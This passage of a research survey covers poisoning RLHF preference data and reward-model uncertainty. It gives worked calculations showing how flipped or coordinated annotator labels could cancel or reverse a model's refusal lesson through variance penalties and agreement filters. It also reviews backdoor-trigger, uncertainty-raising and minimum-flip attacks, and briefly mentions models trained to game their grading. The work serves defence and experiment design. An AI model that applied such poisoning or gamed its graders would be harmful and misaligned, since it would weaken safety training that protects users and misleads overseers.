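A common remedy is to train several reward models, known as an ensemble, and to be cautious where they disagree. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring reward uncertainty, describes ensembles as the predominant approach. If $k$ reward models give an answer the scores $R_1, \ldots, R_k$, a developer can combine them in three ways:

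$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad \min_i R_i, \qquad \hat\mu - \lambda\hat\sigma^2$$

The first is the plain mean, which ignores disagreement. The second takes the lowest score any member gives. The third subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance $\hat\sigma^2$ of the scores.

Early evidence for these rules came from Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human annotators and flipped 25% of its labels to imitate human disagreement. They trained five much smaller reward models on these labels, generated up to 12,500 answers per prompt and kept the answer that the ensemble scored highest. With the noisy labels, answer quality eventually fell when the ensemble's scores were combined using the mean, but not when they were combined using the minimum or the variance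 penalty. All three rules beat a single reward model, by up to about 75%.

Those models were tiny by current standards, and the flipped labels did not target any topic. All five reward models were trained on the same labels, including every false one, and differed only in the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data.

### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a reward model that outputs a probability distribution $p$ over scores instead of a single number. They imagine an adversary who may replace $p$ with a less favourable distribution $Q$, but who pays a price for moving away from $p$. The price is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two. The worst that the adversary can do is

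$$\tilde r = \min_Q\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\right\} = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

and training then uses $\tilde r$ as the reward. When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can't afford to change anything and $\tilde r$ equals the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, it approaches the lowest score in the ensemble. If $p$ is a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the formula becomes exactly

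$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

which is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ here as in the penalty for drifting from the reference model, which saves the developer from tuning $\lambda$, though they note that the two could differ.

The same paper also derives that a developer who averages over the uncertainty, without guarding against the worst case, would raise the reward by $\sigma^2/2\beta$ rather than lower it. The penalty therefore follows from a decision to be cautious, not from uncertainty alone. Hahami and colleagues also warn that the variance is useful only if it tracks the reward model's real lack of knowledge. With five models, the estimated variance has a typical relative error of about 71%.

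### How a refusal can lose its lead

Suppose five reward models give the refusal in the poison-gas pair scores of 2, 2, 1, 0 and 0, and the compliant answer scores of 1.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. The refusal has a mean of 1.0 and a variance of 0.8, while the compliant answer has a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.1. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the penalty coefficient is 1.

| Rule | Refusal | Compliance | Preferred answer |
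|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 | 0.6 | Refusal |
| Minimum | 0.0 | 0.1 | Compliance |
| Mean minus variance | 0.2 | 0.5 | Compliance |
| Exact formula, β = 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.50 | Compliance |

Ideal training would multiply the reference model's odds of refusing by 2.2 if it used the average score, but by 0.55 if it used the variance penalty. The penalty would therefore make the model less likely to refuse than the reference model, which reverses the lesson rather than just discounting it, even though the average score still favours refusal.

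The order changes whenever

$$\lambda\,(\sigma^2_{\text{refuse}} - \sigma^2_{\text{comply}}) > \mu_{\text{refuse}} - \mu_{\text{comply}}$$

In this example, any coefficient above 0.57 puts the refusal behind. With $\beta$ at 1, the coefficient would be 0.5 and the refusal would still score higher, at 0.60 against 0.55. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the coefficient would be 5 and the refusal's score would fall to −3, although no member scored it below 0. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw in the variance penalty, which at small values of $\beta$ can score a response lower than any member of the ensemble does.

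*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) multiplies the penalty for drifting from the reference model by the variance, instead of changing the reward. The ideal policy then weights each answer by $e^{R/(\beta\sigma^2)}$, where $R$ is the estimated reward. Dividing reward by variance gives 1.25 for the refusal and 6 for compliance, which again favours compliance. But subtracting 1 from both rewards would change these ratios to 0 and −4, which would favour the refusal. Preference labels determine only the difference between two scores, so under this rule the result can depend on an arbitrary choice of zero point.

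### Disagreement among ten reward models

Banerjee and colleagues measured how much reward models disagree without any attack by training ten scoring heads on about 50,000 preference pairs from public datasets, including Anthropic's HH data and a safety dataset. Each head was a single linear layer on the same base model, Gemma-2B, which the team had first trained with one head and then frozen.

The ten heads scored the preferred answers in the chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning parts of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The median variance across heads was above 3.8 in every part, and some answers had a variance above 10. The heads also disagreed about the difference in score between the preferred and rejected answers, so the variance can't be explained only by each head shifting all its scores by a constant.

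These numbers are much larger than the 0.8 in the worked example, but they don't show that refusals are at risk. The safety part contains harmless requests that a model should answer as well as dangerous ones it should refuse, so its preferred answers are not all refusals. A reversal also depends on how much more the refusal's score varies than the compliant answer's, and the study did not compare them.

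The spread also need not come from conflicting labels. Fitting a linear head on a frozen base has essentially one best solution wherever the data constrain it, so ten heads trained for long enough on the same pairs would agree there, however much the labels conflicted. Banerjee and colleagues trained theirs for half a pass through the data, so much of the variance may be left over from the random starting values.

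Using the variance still helped. The team trained 80 copies of GPT-2 with the ordinary method and 80 with their variance-aware method, then scored the results with a larger reward model. With the ordinary method, 29% of copies did worse than the untrained model, compared with 5% with the variance-aware method, while the average reward was nearly the same. Most of the training prompts came from general chat benchmarks, so the experiment provides little evidence about refusals.

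Another experiment suggests that disagreement between reward models is a weak guide to the quality of ordinary answers. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) used labels from a larger model to train two reward models that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary answers, the correlation between the two models' disagreement and the larger model's score was −0.05. On strange answers the researchers generated to exploit one of the reward models, it was −0.70. A plain refusal is an ordinary answer, so penalising it for disagreement would probably be closer to adding noise than to giving a useful warning.

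### Disagreement among people and lack of data

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which more data can't remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the first with a handwritten mark that could be a 5 or an S, because people write the two in overlapping ways. Its example of the second is someone who can't tell whether a mushroom is poisonous but could learn to.

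Annotators who disagree about whether a model should discuss physically disciplining a pet create aleatoric uncertainty, as does an attacker who adds conflicting labels. Ensembles mainly measure epistemic uncertainty, such as a reward model's uncertainty about poisons when its training data included hardly any requests about them.

A short calculation shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that $n$ labels all bear on one margin, and that a share $p$ of them are honest. The developer trains each member of the ensemble on a different random sample of these labels. The variance of the members' margins is then approximately

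$$\frac{1}{n\,p\,(1-p)}$$

| Labels flipped | Typical margin | Variance with 20 labels | Variance with 100 labels | Variance with 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.011 |
| 25% | 1.10 | 0.27 | 0.053 | 0.0053 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.0040 |

The variance is lowest when the labels are evenly split. A small change in the margin alters the predicted probability most when the margin is near zero, so the labels determine the margin most precisely there. With half of 1,000 labels flipped, every member estimates a margin of about zero. This removes the lesson, but the estimates vary so little that the penalty has almost no effect.

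In the worked example, the margin would have a variance of 0.9 if the two scores varied independently. Evenly split labels would produce that much variance only if there were four or five of them. An attacker who wants this kind of uncertainty would do better to keep labels about the lesson out of the dataset, for example by getting a filter on annotator agreement to remove pairs. Fewer labels mean more variance, so a filter that removed 80% of a slice would increase the variance of its margin fivefold. The filter and the penalty could therefore reinforce each other.

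Ensembles whose members all see the same data should behave similarly. In one design that *RewardUQ* evaluates, the training loss keeps each member close to its own random starting values. The members keep their initial differences where labels are scarce, but plentiful labels pull them together, even when those labels conflict.

The calculation treats all pairs in the slice as interchangeable, which may be wrong for a large network that memorises individual pairs. Such a network could fit an honest label on one prompt and a false label on a similar one. Members of an ensemble of these networks might then disagree about new prompts that fall between the two, so conflict could raise the ensemble's variance after all. Neither Coste and colleagues nor Banerjee and colleagues tested this by concentrating conflicting labels on one topic.

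The same blind spot affects developers who use uncertainty to choose which pairs to send to annotators next. If the ensemble's members agreed on a margin of zero, their measured uncertainty would be low, so the developer would not collect more labels for the damaged slice. A measure that counts a small margin as uncertainty would flag the slice.

### Reward models that register conflict

Some reward models are designed to represent disagreement among people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, estimate a distribution of scores for each answer, so that an answer some people like and others dislike gets a wide one. If the scores of answers A and B are independent and Gaussian, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

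$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With the means and variances from the worked example, this comes to 0.66. An attacker who flipped about a third of the labels on the pair could therefore produce labels that fit those values.

The same labels fit other values equally well, because only the sum of the two variances appears in the formula. If the variance were 0.1 for refusing and 0.8 for complying, the probability would still be 0.66. The penalised scores would be 0.9 for refusing and −0.2 for complying, so the penalty would widen the refusal's lead from 0.4 to 1.1. Labels on this pair alone can't determine which answer is more uncertain, which depends on how each answer, or others like it, fares in other comparisons. An exactly even split of labels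 is even less informative, since equal means fit it whatever the variances are.

In the one experiment that bears directly on this, penalising uncertainty favoured refusals. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's HH data. For one part of the data, annotators chose the more helpful answer, and for the other, they chose the answer that avoided helping with harmful requests. The reward models were not given the instruction behind each label, and they assigned greater uncertainty where the two aims conflicted. The researchers then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Penalising uncertainty greatly reduced how often the reward models preferred the jailbroken answer, because it lowered the scores of compliant answers.

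The same pattern may hold elsewhere. Refusals tend to resemble one another whatever the request, so a reward model usually has plenty of data about them. Compliant answers to dangerous requests are rarer and more varied. To make the model more uncertain about refusals than about compliance, an attacker would have to get refusals rated inconsistently against many kinds of answer while keeping ratings of compliance consistent. That would probably disturb refusals on other topics and make the attack easier to notice.

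Ratings of single answers would let an attacker choose which answer looks uncertain, which labels on a single pair don't allow. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) proposes reducing a reward both when an ensemble disagrees and when annotators' ratings vary. Suppose three annotators rate a refusal, and one of them, an attacker, gives it −1 while the other two give it 1. The variance of the ratings is 1.33. If the attacker rates the compliant answer as the honest annotators do, the variance of its ratings stays low, so only the refusal looks uncertain.

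The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests with simple grid worlds and simulated robots. The tests did not include language models. They used simulated annotators and random noise, so they did not include coordinated attackers either. Singha assumes that the reward's expected error is limited wherever uncertainty is low. Under this assumption, a correct reward can still have high uncertainty, which an attacker would try to cause. HelpSteer2 contains the ratings needed for this penalty, although its publishers do not use it.

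An older method for classifiers comes closest to suppression through the labels alone. In *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention* (2019), a network can abstain on training examples instead of fitting their labels. When label errors correlate with some feature of the data, the network learns to treat that feature as a sign of unreliable labels. If false labels clustered on requests about poisons, the network could learn to treat the topic as such a sign, and might then ignore correct labels on it too. Ordinary reward models and DPO have no option to abstain, so the result does not carry over to them directly.

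### Experiments that raised uncertainty on purpose

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can make a model less certain about chosen inputs without making it less accurate. In its example, a lender sends applications to a slow manual review whenever its model is unsure. A dishonest lender could deter a group of applicants by making the model unsure about them. The attack, called Mirage, trains the model to give nearly equal probabilities to all outcomes for that group, with a slight lead for the correct one. It uses the normal loss for everyone else.

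On loan data, Mirage targeted people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements, a group that made up about 2% of the data. It aimed to make the model about 60% confident in the correct outcome for this group. The model's overall accuracy was 91.7% before the attack and 91.8% after it, and its accuracy on the targeted group also held steady, so an audit of accuracy alone would have missed the attack.

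Mirage assumes that the attacker owns the model and can rewrite its loss. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that flipped labels might have a similar effect, but they expect this to be harder to tune and more likely to reduce accuracy. In theory, flipping 40% of the labels on a two-way choice would lead to the same 60% confidence, which in preference training means a smaller margin. Every member of an ensemble trained on those labels would tend towards that margin, so the attack would weaken the lesson without triggering a penalty on disagreement.

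The attack can also be detected, because the model is right much more often than its confidence implies. On the loan data, the average gap between confidence and accuracy roughly tripled. A developer with a trusted set of refusal pairs could compare a reward model's confidence with its accuracy in the same way. But Rabanser and colleagues found that detection became less reliable as they removed examples of the targeted group from the test data, so the trusted pairs would need to cover the lesson under attack.

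A second attack makes a model less certain when a trigger appears in the question. In *Uncertainty is Fragile*, Zeng, Jin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four language models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a secret phrase or a change of style. For those questions, an extra term in the loss pushed the model towards equal probabilities for every option, while the usual loss preserved its top answer. With a short phrase as the trigger, uncertainty rose on every test question for three of the models and on 97.2% for the fourth, counting any increase, however small. On medical questions, it rose in only 57.2% of cases for one model.

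The attacker in this experiment chose the fine-tuning data, designed the loss, and had to place the trigger in the user's prompt. A labeller who wants to suppress refusals controls neither the loss nor what later users type. The experiment also measured a language model's uncertainty about its own answers, not a reward model's uncertainty about their quality.

Other attacks happen after training. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker who makes small changes to an image to raise or lower a trained model's uncertainty about it. In one scenario, false uncertainty about medical scans burdens doctors with needless checks, but the paper's experiments only lowered uncertainty. Ledda and colleagues later studied both directions and found that training a classifier on deliberately altered images narrows the range of uncertainty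 an attacker can reach. In both papers, the attacker must alter each input after training, which a labeller has no opportunity to do.

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues came closer to preference training by attacking reward models directly. They trained a language model to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored low, and it succeeded more than 80% of the time against leading reward models of early 2025. The attacker needed scores from both reward models throughout its training. Its answers were odd, with missing punctuation or random text in the middle. The attack finds answers on which reward models already disagree, and does not change how they score a normal refusal.

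None of these experiments tested the labeller's attack directly. A direct test would flip labels only on refusal pairs, train an ensemble on the result, and compare the variance of its scores for refusals and compliant answers. It would also have to vary the number of labelled refusal pairs, because the theory predicts that the same share of flips affects an ensemble very differently when there are 20 labels than when there are 1,000.

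## Experiments on poisoned preference data

Most experiments with poisoned preference data try to teach a model something new, such as complying when a secret word appears or writing longer answers. A few come close to suppression by weakening a reward model's judgement of safety while leaving its other judgements almost unchanged. They did this by outweighing or offsetting honest labels, and none did it by triggering a rule that discounts those labels.

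### Early experiments

Rando and Tramèr simulated their malicious annotator on Anthropic's harmlessness data, which has about 42,500 pairs. They added a secret word to some prompts and swapped the labels on those pairs, then trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often the smaller reward model scored the safer answer higher.

| Pairs poisoned | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with the secret word |
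|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

A reward model with no preference either way would score 50%, and one with exactly the opposite preferences to the clean model would score about 27%. So 212 poisoned pairs slightly more than cancelled the lesson, and poisoning 10% of the data reversed it completely.

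The finished language models were harder to corrupt. At both model sizes, the secret word triggered harmful answers only once 5% of the pairs were false. When the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder, 3% was enough, but the effect hardly spread to other topics.

Other early attacks promoted a behaviour instead of removing one. Baumgärtner and colleagues' *Best-of-Venom* injected preference pairs that favoured texts containing chosen keywords. According to Entezami and Naseh's summary, the trained model then wrote about those keywords with the sentiment the attacker wanted. RankPoison (2024) flips existing labels to make a model's answers longer without otherwise changing them much.

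*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 models under similar attacks. In one test, the researchers chose a quality such as helpfulness or honesty, flipped 5% of the pairs in the UltraFeedback dataset so that the answer weaker in that quality was marked as preferred, and added an innocuous trigger sentence to those prompts. With the trigger present, helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points depending on the model, but honesty fell by less than 12. Without the trigger, scores usually moved by less than two points. Larger models were not consistently more resistant to the attacks.

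In these trigger attacks, every pair that contains the trigger has a false label, so those pairs contain no conflicting labels for a filter to detect. The attacks are therefore good evidence about reversing a lesson but poor evidence about suppressing one.

### Does tolerance of label noise protect a model?

Rando and Tramèr were surprised by the language models' resistance to poisoning. They hypothesized that preference training already has to tolerate many wrong labels, because human annotators often disagree, and that this tolerance may also make deliberate poisoning less effective.

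The paper's results are better explained by the language model rarely seeing the secret trigger word than by tolerance of noisy labels. If that tolerance were the main protection, it should have protected the reward model, which learns from the labels. But at 4% poisoning the reward model was already almost fully reversed, while the language model trained on its scores still behaved safely. The resistance arose in the reinforcement learning step, where the attacker can neither write nor label the answers and only a few prompts contain the trigger. A second pass through the prompts made the attack work at 3% poisoning, which suggests that the language model had seen the trigger too rarely in a single pass.

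Fu and colleagues' comparison of training methods also counts against the hypothesis. On Anthropic's data, their attack scored an average of 28.6 against robust DPO and 30.0 against ordinary DPO, so a loss designed for noisy labels gave almost no extra protection. The attack scored only 22.7 against another loss, IPO, but behaviour without the trigger changed more with IPO than with ordinary DPO.

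Even if the hypothesis is right, it concerns attackers who want their false labels accepted as correct. An attacker who wants to suppress a lesson needs the developer to treat the labels as noise, so a pipeline with more ways to tolerate noise might be easier to exploit.

### Flips chosen for their effect on safety

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) report the experimental result closest to suppression. They flipped between 0.5% and 5% of the labels in a set of about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets, trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on the set, and tested the models on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench.

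The researchers chose which pairs to flip in three ways. The first was random selection. The second took the pairs for which a clean reward model's scores for the two answers differed most. The third used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The researchers identified 32 safety-related features and flipped the pairs in which those features most clearly separated the preferred answer from the rejected one.

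With no flips, the smaller model scored 92.3 on safety and 89.4 on chat.

| How the team chose the pairs | Safety, 0.5% flipped | Safety, 1% | Safety, 2.5% | Safety, 5% | Chat, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 93.2 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Largest difference in reward | 89.9 | 86.1 | 82.0 | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Safety features | 83.1 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 71.8 | 91.3 |

About 500 well-chosen flips reduced safety, while 5,000 random ones did not. A model's tolerance of random noise is therefore little evidence that it can withstand an attacker who picks the labels. The larger model showed the same pattern. Its safety score fell from 94.9 to 75.1 at 5% poisoning, with a chat score of 90.5.

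The scores don't show whether the flips cancelled the lesson or reversed it. Accuracy would fall from 92.3 to 71.8 if the model lost all preference on roughly half of the safety pairs, or if it reversed its preference on roughly a quarter of them. The margins would distinguish the two cases, but the paper reports only accuracy. Some of the fall may also be unrelated to refusals, since RewardBench's safety part includes harmless requests.

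The attacker in this study had access to the whole dataset and a reward model trained on it. A dishonest dataset owner might have both, but an annotator with a few dozen votes would not. Shi and colleagues also tested only the reward model, and Rando and Tramèr's results show that damaging the reward model does not always damage the language model trained with it.

### Flips on a single topic

Entezami and Naseh tested their malicious training platform on 6,192 pairs from Anthropic's data, a quarter of which contained hate speech according to their classifier. They flipped 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the labels on the hate speech pairs and left the other labels unchanged. This experiment comes closest to the theory of cancellation because it varied the share of flipped labels within one topic.

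| Labels flipped in the slice | Labels flipped in the dataset | DistilBERT accuracy | GPT-2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 65.7% | 66.7% |
| 25% | 6.25% | 63.7% | 65.6% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 62.7% | 66.0% |
| 75% | 18.75% | 59.9% | 63.0% |
| 100% | 25% | 59.1% | 63.4% |

These figures cover all topics, so the effect on the hate-speech pairs has to be inferred. Suppose that a quarter of the test pairs also concern hate speech and that accuracy on the others stays the same. Cancelling the lesson would then lower the accuracy of DistilBERT, one of the two small reward models, to about 61.8%, close to the 62.7% measured with half the hate-speech labels flipped. Reversing the lesson would lower it to about 57.9%, close to the 59.1% measured with all of them flipped. GPT-2's accuracy should have dropped to about 62.5% and 58.3%, but it hardly changed with half flipped and fell only to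 63.4% with all flipped.

The team then used each reward model to train three versions of GPT-2, the largest with 762 million parameters, and scored their answers with the clean reward model. Answers generally scored lower after poisoned training, most clearly when the whole slice was flipped. Entezami and Naseh report a significant change even with a quarter of the slice flipped. According to the formula for the best-fitting margin, flipping a quarter should weaken a lesson without cancelling it, so a noticeable change is plausible.

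With the fully poisoned reward model, the largest model produced low-quality text that scored near zero, which looks more like general damage than a change in how it handles hate speech. The paper doesn't measure performance on other topics separately. A slice that makes up a quarter of the data is also far larger than any single class of dangerous request is likely to be.

### How many flips an attack needs

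Two theoretical papers from 2026 analyze how few labels an attacker would need to flip, changing nothing else, to steer training to a chosen result. Their formulas also apply to cancellation, although neither paper discusses it.

Yang and colleagues start from a simple fact about DPO. In the poison-gas example, a correct label pushed the margin up by 0.18 and a wrong one pushed it down by 0.82, so swapping one for the other changes the total push by exactly 1. The two strengths are $\sigma(-g)$ and $\sigma(g)$, which add up to 1 at any margin $g$, so the change never depends on how much the model has already learned. In a log-linear model, where each answer has a fixed vector of features $\psi$, flipping one label shifts the gradient by

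$$\beta\,\big(\psi_{\text{preferred}} - \psi_{\text{rejected}}\big)$$

at every point in training. An attacker then has to find a set of pairs whose fixed shifts add up to the required total. This is computationally hard in general, though approximate methods exist. For a real neural network the features change as the model learns, so the shift is no longer constant.

If no feature vector is longer than 1, each shift has length at most $2\beta$. The number of flips $K$ must then satisfy

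$$K \ge \frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert}{2\beta}$$

where $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the clean loss at the model the attacker wants. It measures how hard the honest data would pull training away from that model. Yang and colleagues observe that a smaller $\beta$ makes each flip weaker. An attacker who wants cancellation gains nothing or loses nothing from this, because a smaller $\beta$ weakens the pull of the honest labels by the same factor.

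In experiments on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the team planted a set of label flips, 7 among 50 pairs in one test, and showed that the search methods could recover it. Training on the recovered flips gave nearly the same model as training on the planted ones. Because the team built each target from a known set of flips, the tests can't show how often an attacker could reach a target they wanted. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes versions of DPO designed to withstand a limited number of such flips.

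*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* works with a reward model that has a fixed set of features. Let $\phi_i$ be the difference in features between the two answers of pair $i$, $w$ the weights that training learns, and $\theta_i$ the share of labels that favour the first answer. Training stops where

$$\sum_i \phi_i\,\sigma(w\cdot\phi_i) = \sum_i \phi_i\,\theta_i$$

The labels affect the reward model only through the sum on the right, so any two sets of labels with the same sum produce the same model. When a dataset has many more pairs than the model has features, many sets of labels have the same sum, and the attacker can look for the one that needs the fewest flips.

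The paper also proves a minimum. Some part of any change to the labels has no effect on the sum. If $d_i$ is what remains for pair $i$ after removing that part, the attacker must change at least

$$\frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{\max_i |d_i|}$$

labels in total. For example, if $d_i$ is 0.05 on 2,000 pairs and zero elsewhere, the minimum is 100 flips. On artificial data, the cheapest attack generally cost more than this bound, and savings appeared once there were about five times as many pairs as features. With fixed features, a richer set of them makes attacks more expensive.

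The researchers then applied the method to RankPoison, an attack that had flipped 5% of the labels to make answers longer, and trained three models of up to 13 billion parameters with DPO. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with about 74,000 pairs, the method required 8% to 13% fewer flips, and answers were about as long as under the original attack or longer. On Anthropic's larger dataset, it required 20% to 30% fewer flips, but the attack was less effective. Phi-3.5-mini's answers were only 27% longer than normal, compared with 55% under the original attack. The paper does not report any safety results.

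#### What the formulas imply for cancellation

Under either paper's formula, a lesson disappears when the false labels carry half of its total weight, which may be more or fewer than half of the labels. Suppose that a slice has 100 refusal pairs that all teach along one shared feature, 20 of them with strength 4 and 80 with strength 1. The total strength is 160, so false labels with a combined strength of 80 bring the margin to zero. Flipping the 20 strongest pairs would be enough, but an attacker who flipped only weak pairs would need to flip all 80.

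The earlier result that cancellation requires half of the labels assumed equal weights. Unequal weights would help to explain why a few hundred selected flips had a much larger effect than random ones in Shi and colleagues' experiment. An attacker would still need to know which pairs have large weights, and this can change during training in a network that learns its own features.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

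Researchers usually describe an attack by the share of data it changes, assuming that more honest data dilutes it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where more honest data strengthened the attack. They used supervised fine-tuning on example answers, not preference pairs.

In the main experiment, a copy of the model Qwen3-8B instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Training a fresh copy on these lists alone had no visible effect. A copy trained on these lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users answered 72% of Michael's unrelated questions in German and answered everyone else in English.

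Clarke and colleagues suggest that this comes from ambiguity. In the poisoned examples, the name and the number task always occur together, and training finds it easier to attach the German habit to the task. Clean examples show the task without the habit, which leaves the name as the explanation. They express the strength of the learned habit as

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

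where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and $q$ measures how closely the clean ones resemble the poisoned ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ stand for how strongly training resists attaching the habit to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the habit's strength rises from 0.03 with no clean data to 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched examples.

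A test on images is closer to label flipping. The team put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The network then misread 9.8% of patched pictures of digits that had not been poisoned in training. After the team added 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 to the training data, the network misread 60.5% of those patched pictures.

The safety experiment had a smaller effect. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming the way its work was graded, under a prompt that asked it to. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt. A model trained on a mixture in which they made up a fifth of the data did so 15.7% of the time, with no increase under a normal prompt.

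All of these attacks add a behaviour that appears with a trigger, and the effect in the German experiment vanished when the team removed the names. Still, something similar could happen with preference labels. Honest refusal pairs on neighbouring topics might help a model tie false labels to the one topic under attack, which would make the damage narrower and harder to notice. Nobody has tested this. The results have a more immediate consequence for auditing, because a developer who trains on a suspicious batch alone and sees no harm has not shown that the batch is harmless in the full dataset.

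### The missing experiment

| Experiment | What the attacker controls | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and labels on some pairs | Reversal when the trigger appears |
| Fu and colleagues | Prompts, labels and sometimes answers on some pairs | Reversal or promotion of a name when the trigger appears |
| Shi and colleagues | Any label, with a trained reward model as a guide | Cancellation or reversal of part of the safety lesson |
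| Entezami and Naseh | The whole training platform | Weakening, then probably reversal |
| Yang and colleagues | Any label, with full knowledge of the data | A model chosen in advance |
| *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* | Any label, with full knowledge of the data | Longer answers |
| Clarke and colleagues | Some fine-tuning examples | A new behaviour when the trigger appears |

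None of these experiments shows discounting, and a brief search found no study that flipped labels to trigger filtering, down-weighting or an uncertainty penalty. Existing datasets and methods would be enough to run one.

The target lesson needs clean data, which is scarce in existing preference datasets. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that the preferred answer is itself unsafe in 82% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs examined, because annotators marked the safer of two answers. In Anthropic's data, the rejected answer is usually safe as well. Only 16% of the PKU-SafeRLHF data and 8% of Anthropic's paired a safe preferred answer with an unsafe rejected one. Flipping labels on the raw data would mix refusals with choices between two harmful answers. Researchers could also begin with a harmless stand-in, such as teaching a model to decline requests for horoscopes, so that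 publishing the details would put nobody at risk.

Each pair would need several votes, with honest votes disagreeing at a rate realistic for the topic. The main comparison would vary two factors independently: whether the attacker flips votes in the target slice, and whether the developer's discounting rule is on. Two further conditions would rule out other explanations.

| Condition | Votes in the target slice | Rule | What it measures |
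|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Honest | Off | How well the model normally learns the lesson |
| Clean with rule | Honest | On | What the rule costs without an attack |
| Attack | Some flipped | Off | Ordinary weakening or cancellation |
| Attack with rule | Some flipped | On | Weakening and discounting together |
| Scattered flips | Same number of flips, spread over the dataset | On | Whether concentration matters |
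| Deletion | Honest, minus the pairs the rule removed under attack | Off | The effect of losing data alone |

The effect of discounting is the extra damage the attack does when the rule is on. If flips lower the refusal margin by 0.5 without the rule and by 2 with it, discounting accounts for 1.5. If the two drops are equal, the rule did not help the attacker. A negative difference, which is quite possible, would mean the rule protected the lesson.

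Suppose two-fifths of a vendor's annotators are attackers, five annotators label each pair, and a filter keeps only pairs with at least 80% agreement. If the vendor assigns annotators at random, the filter removes about 58% of the slice. Honest annotators win on about 80% of the remaining pairs, compared with 68% under a plain majority vote, so the developer has less but better data. If the attackers instead arrange for exactly two of them to vote on each pair, the filter removes the whole slice, even though honest annotators hold the majority on every pair. The experiment should include both arrangements, since the same number of false votes could help the lesson under random assignment and erase it under coordination.

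Experiments also need to vary the slice size, from perhaps 20 pairs to 1,000. A model may learn a lesson from the 420 pairs that remain out of 1,000, but not from the eight that remain out of 20.

The most direct measurement is the margin of refusal over compliance on new prompts from the target topic, with labels the attacker never touched. A margin clearly below zero indicates reversal. If the margin is near zero, how much honest data remained after the rule was applied helps distinguish cancellation from discounting. If the rule is a penalty, researchers should also record the score variance separately for refusals and compliant answers.

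Researchers should then train a language model in each condition and compare its refusal rate with the reference model's. Detecting a fall in refusals from 80% to 70% takes about 300 test prompts per condition, and several training runs to account for random variation. Researchers should also test the same models on related dangerous topics, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and ordinary chat questions. These tests are needed to distinguish an attack that suppresses one lesson from one that makes the model worse at everything.

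Finally, the researchers should count the pairs that the rule removed from each topic and give those counts, without the votes, to someone who does not know which topic was the target. If that person can easily identify the target, the attack may be of little use to an attacker even if it works.

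## Experiments on defences against flipped labels and what they discard

A developer who suspects false labels can delete the riskiest pairs, give contested ones less weight, or compare the data with a few checked examples. In experiments, each approach limits some attacks but also discards or weakens correct data. This loss matters because discarding refusal pairs helps the attacker suppress the lesson they teach. Defences that set weights without using the labels have an advantage because conflicting labels can't change those weights.

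### Trimming the pairs that could do the most harm

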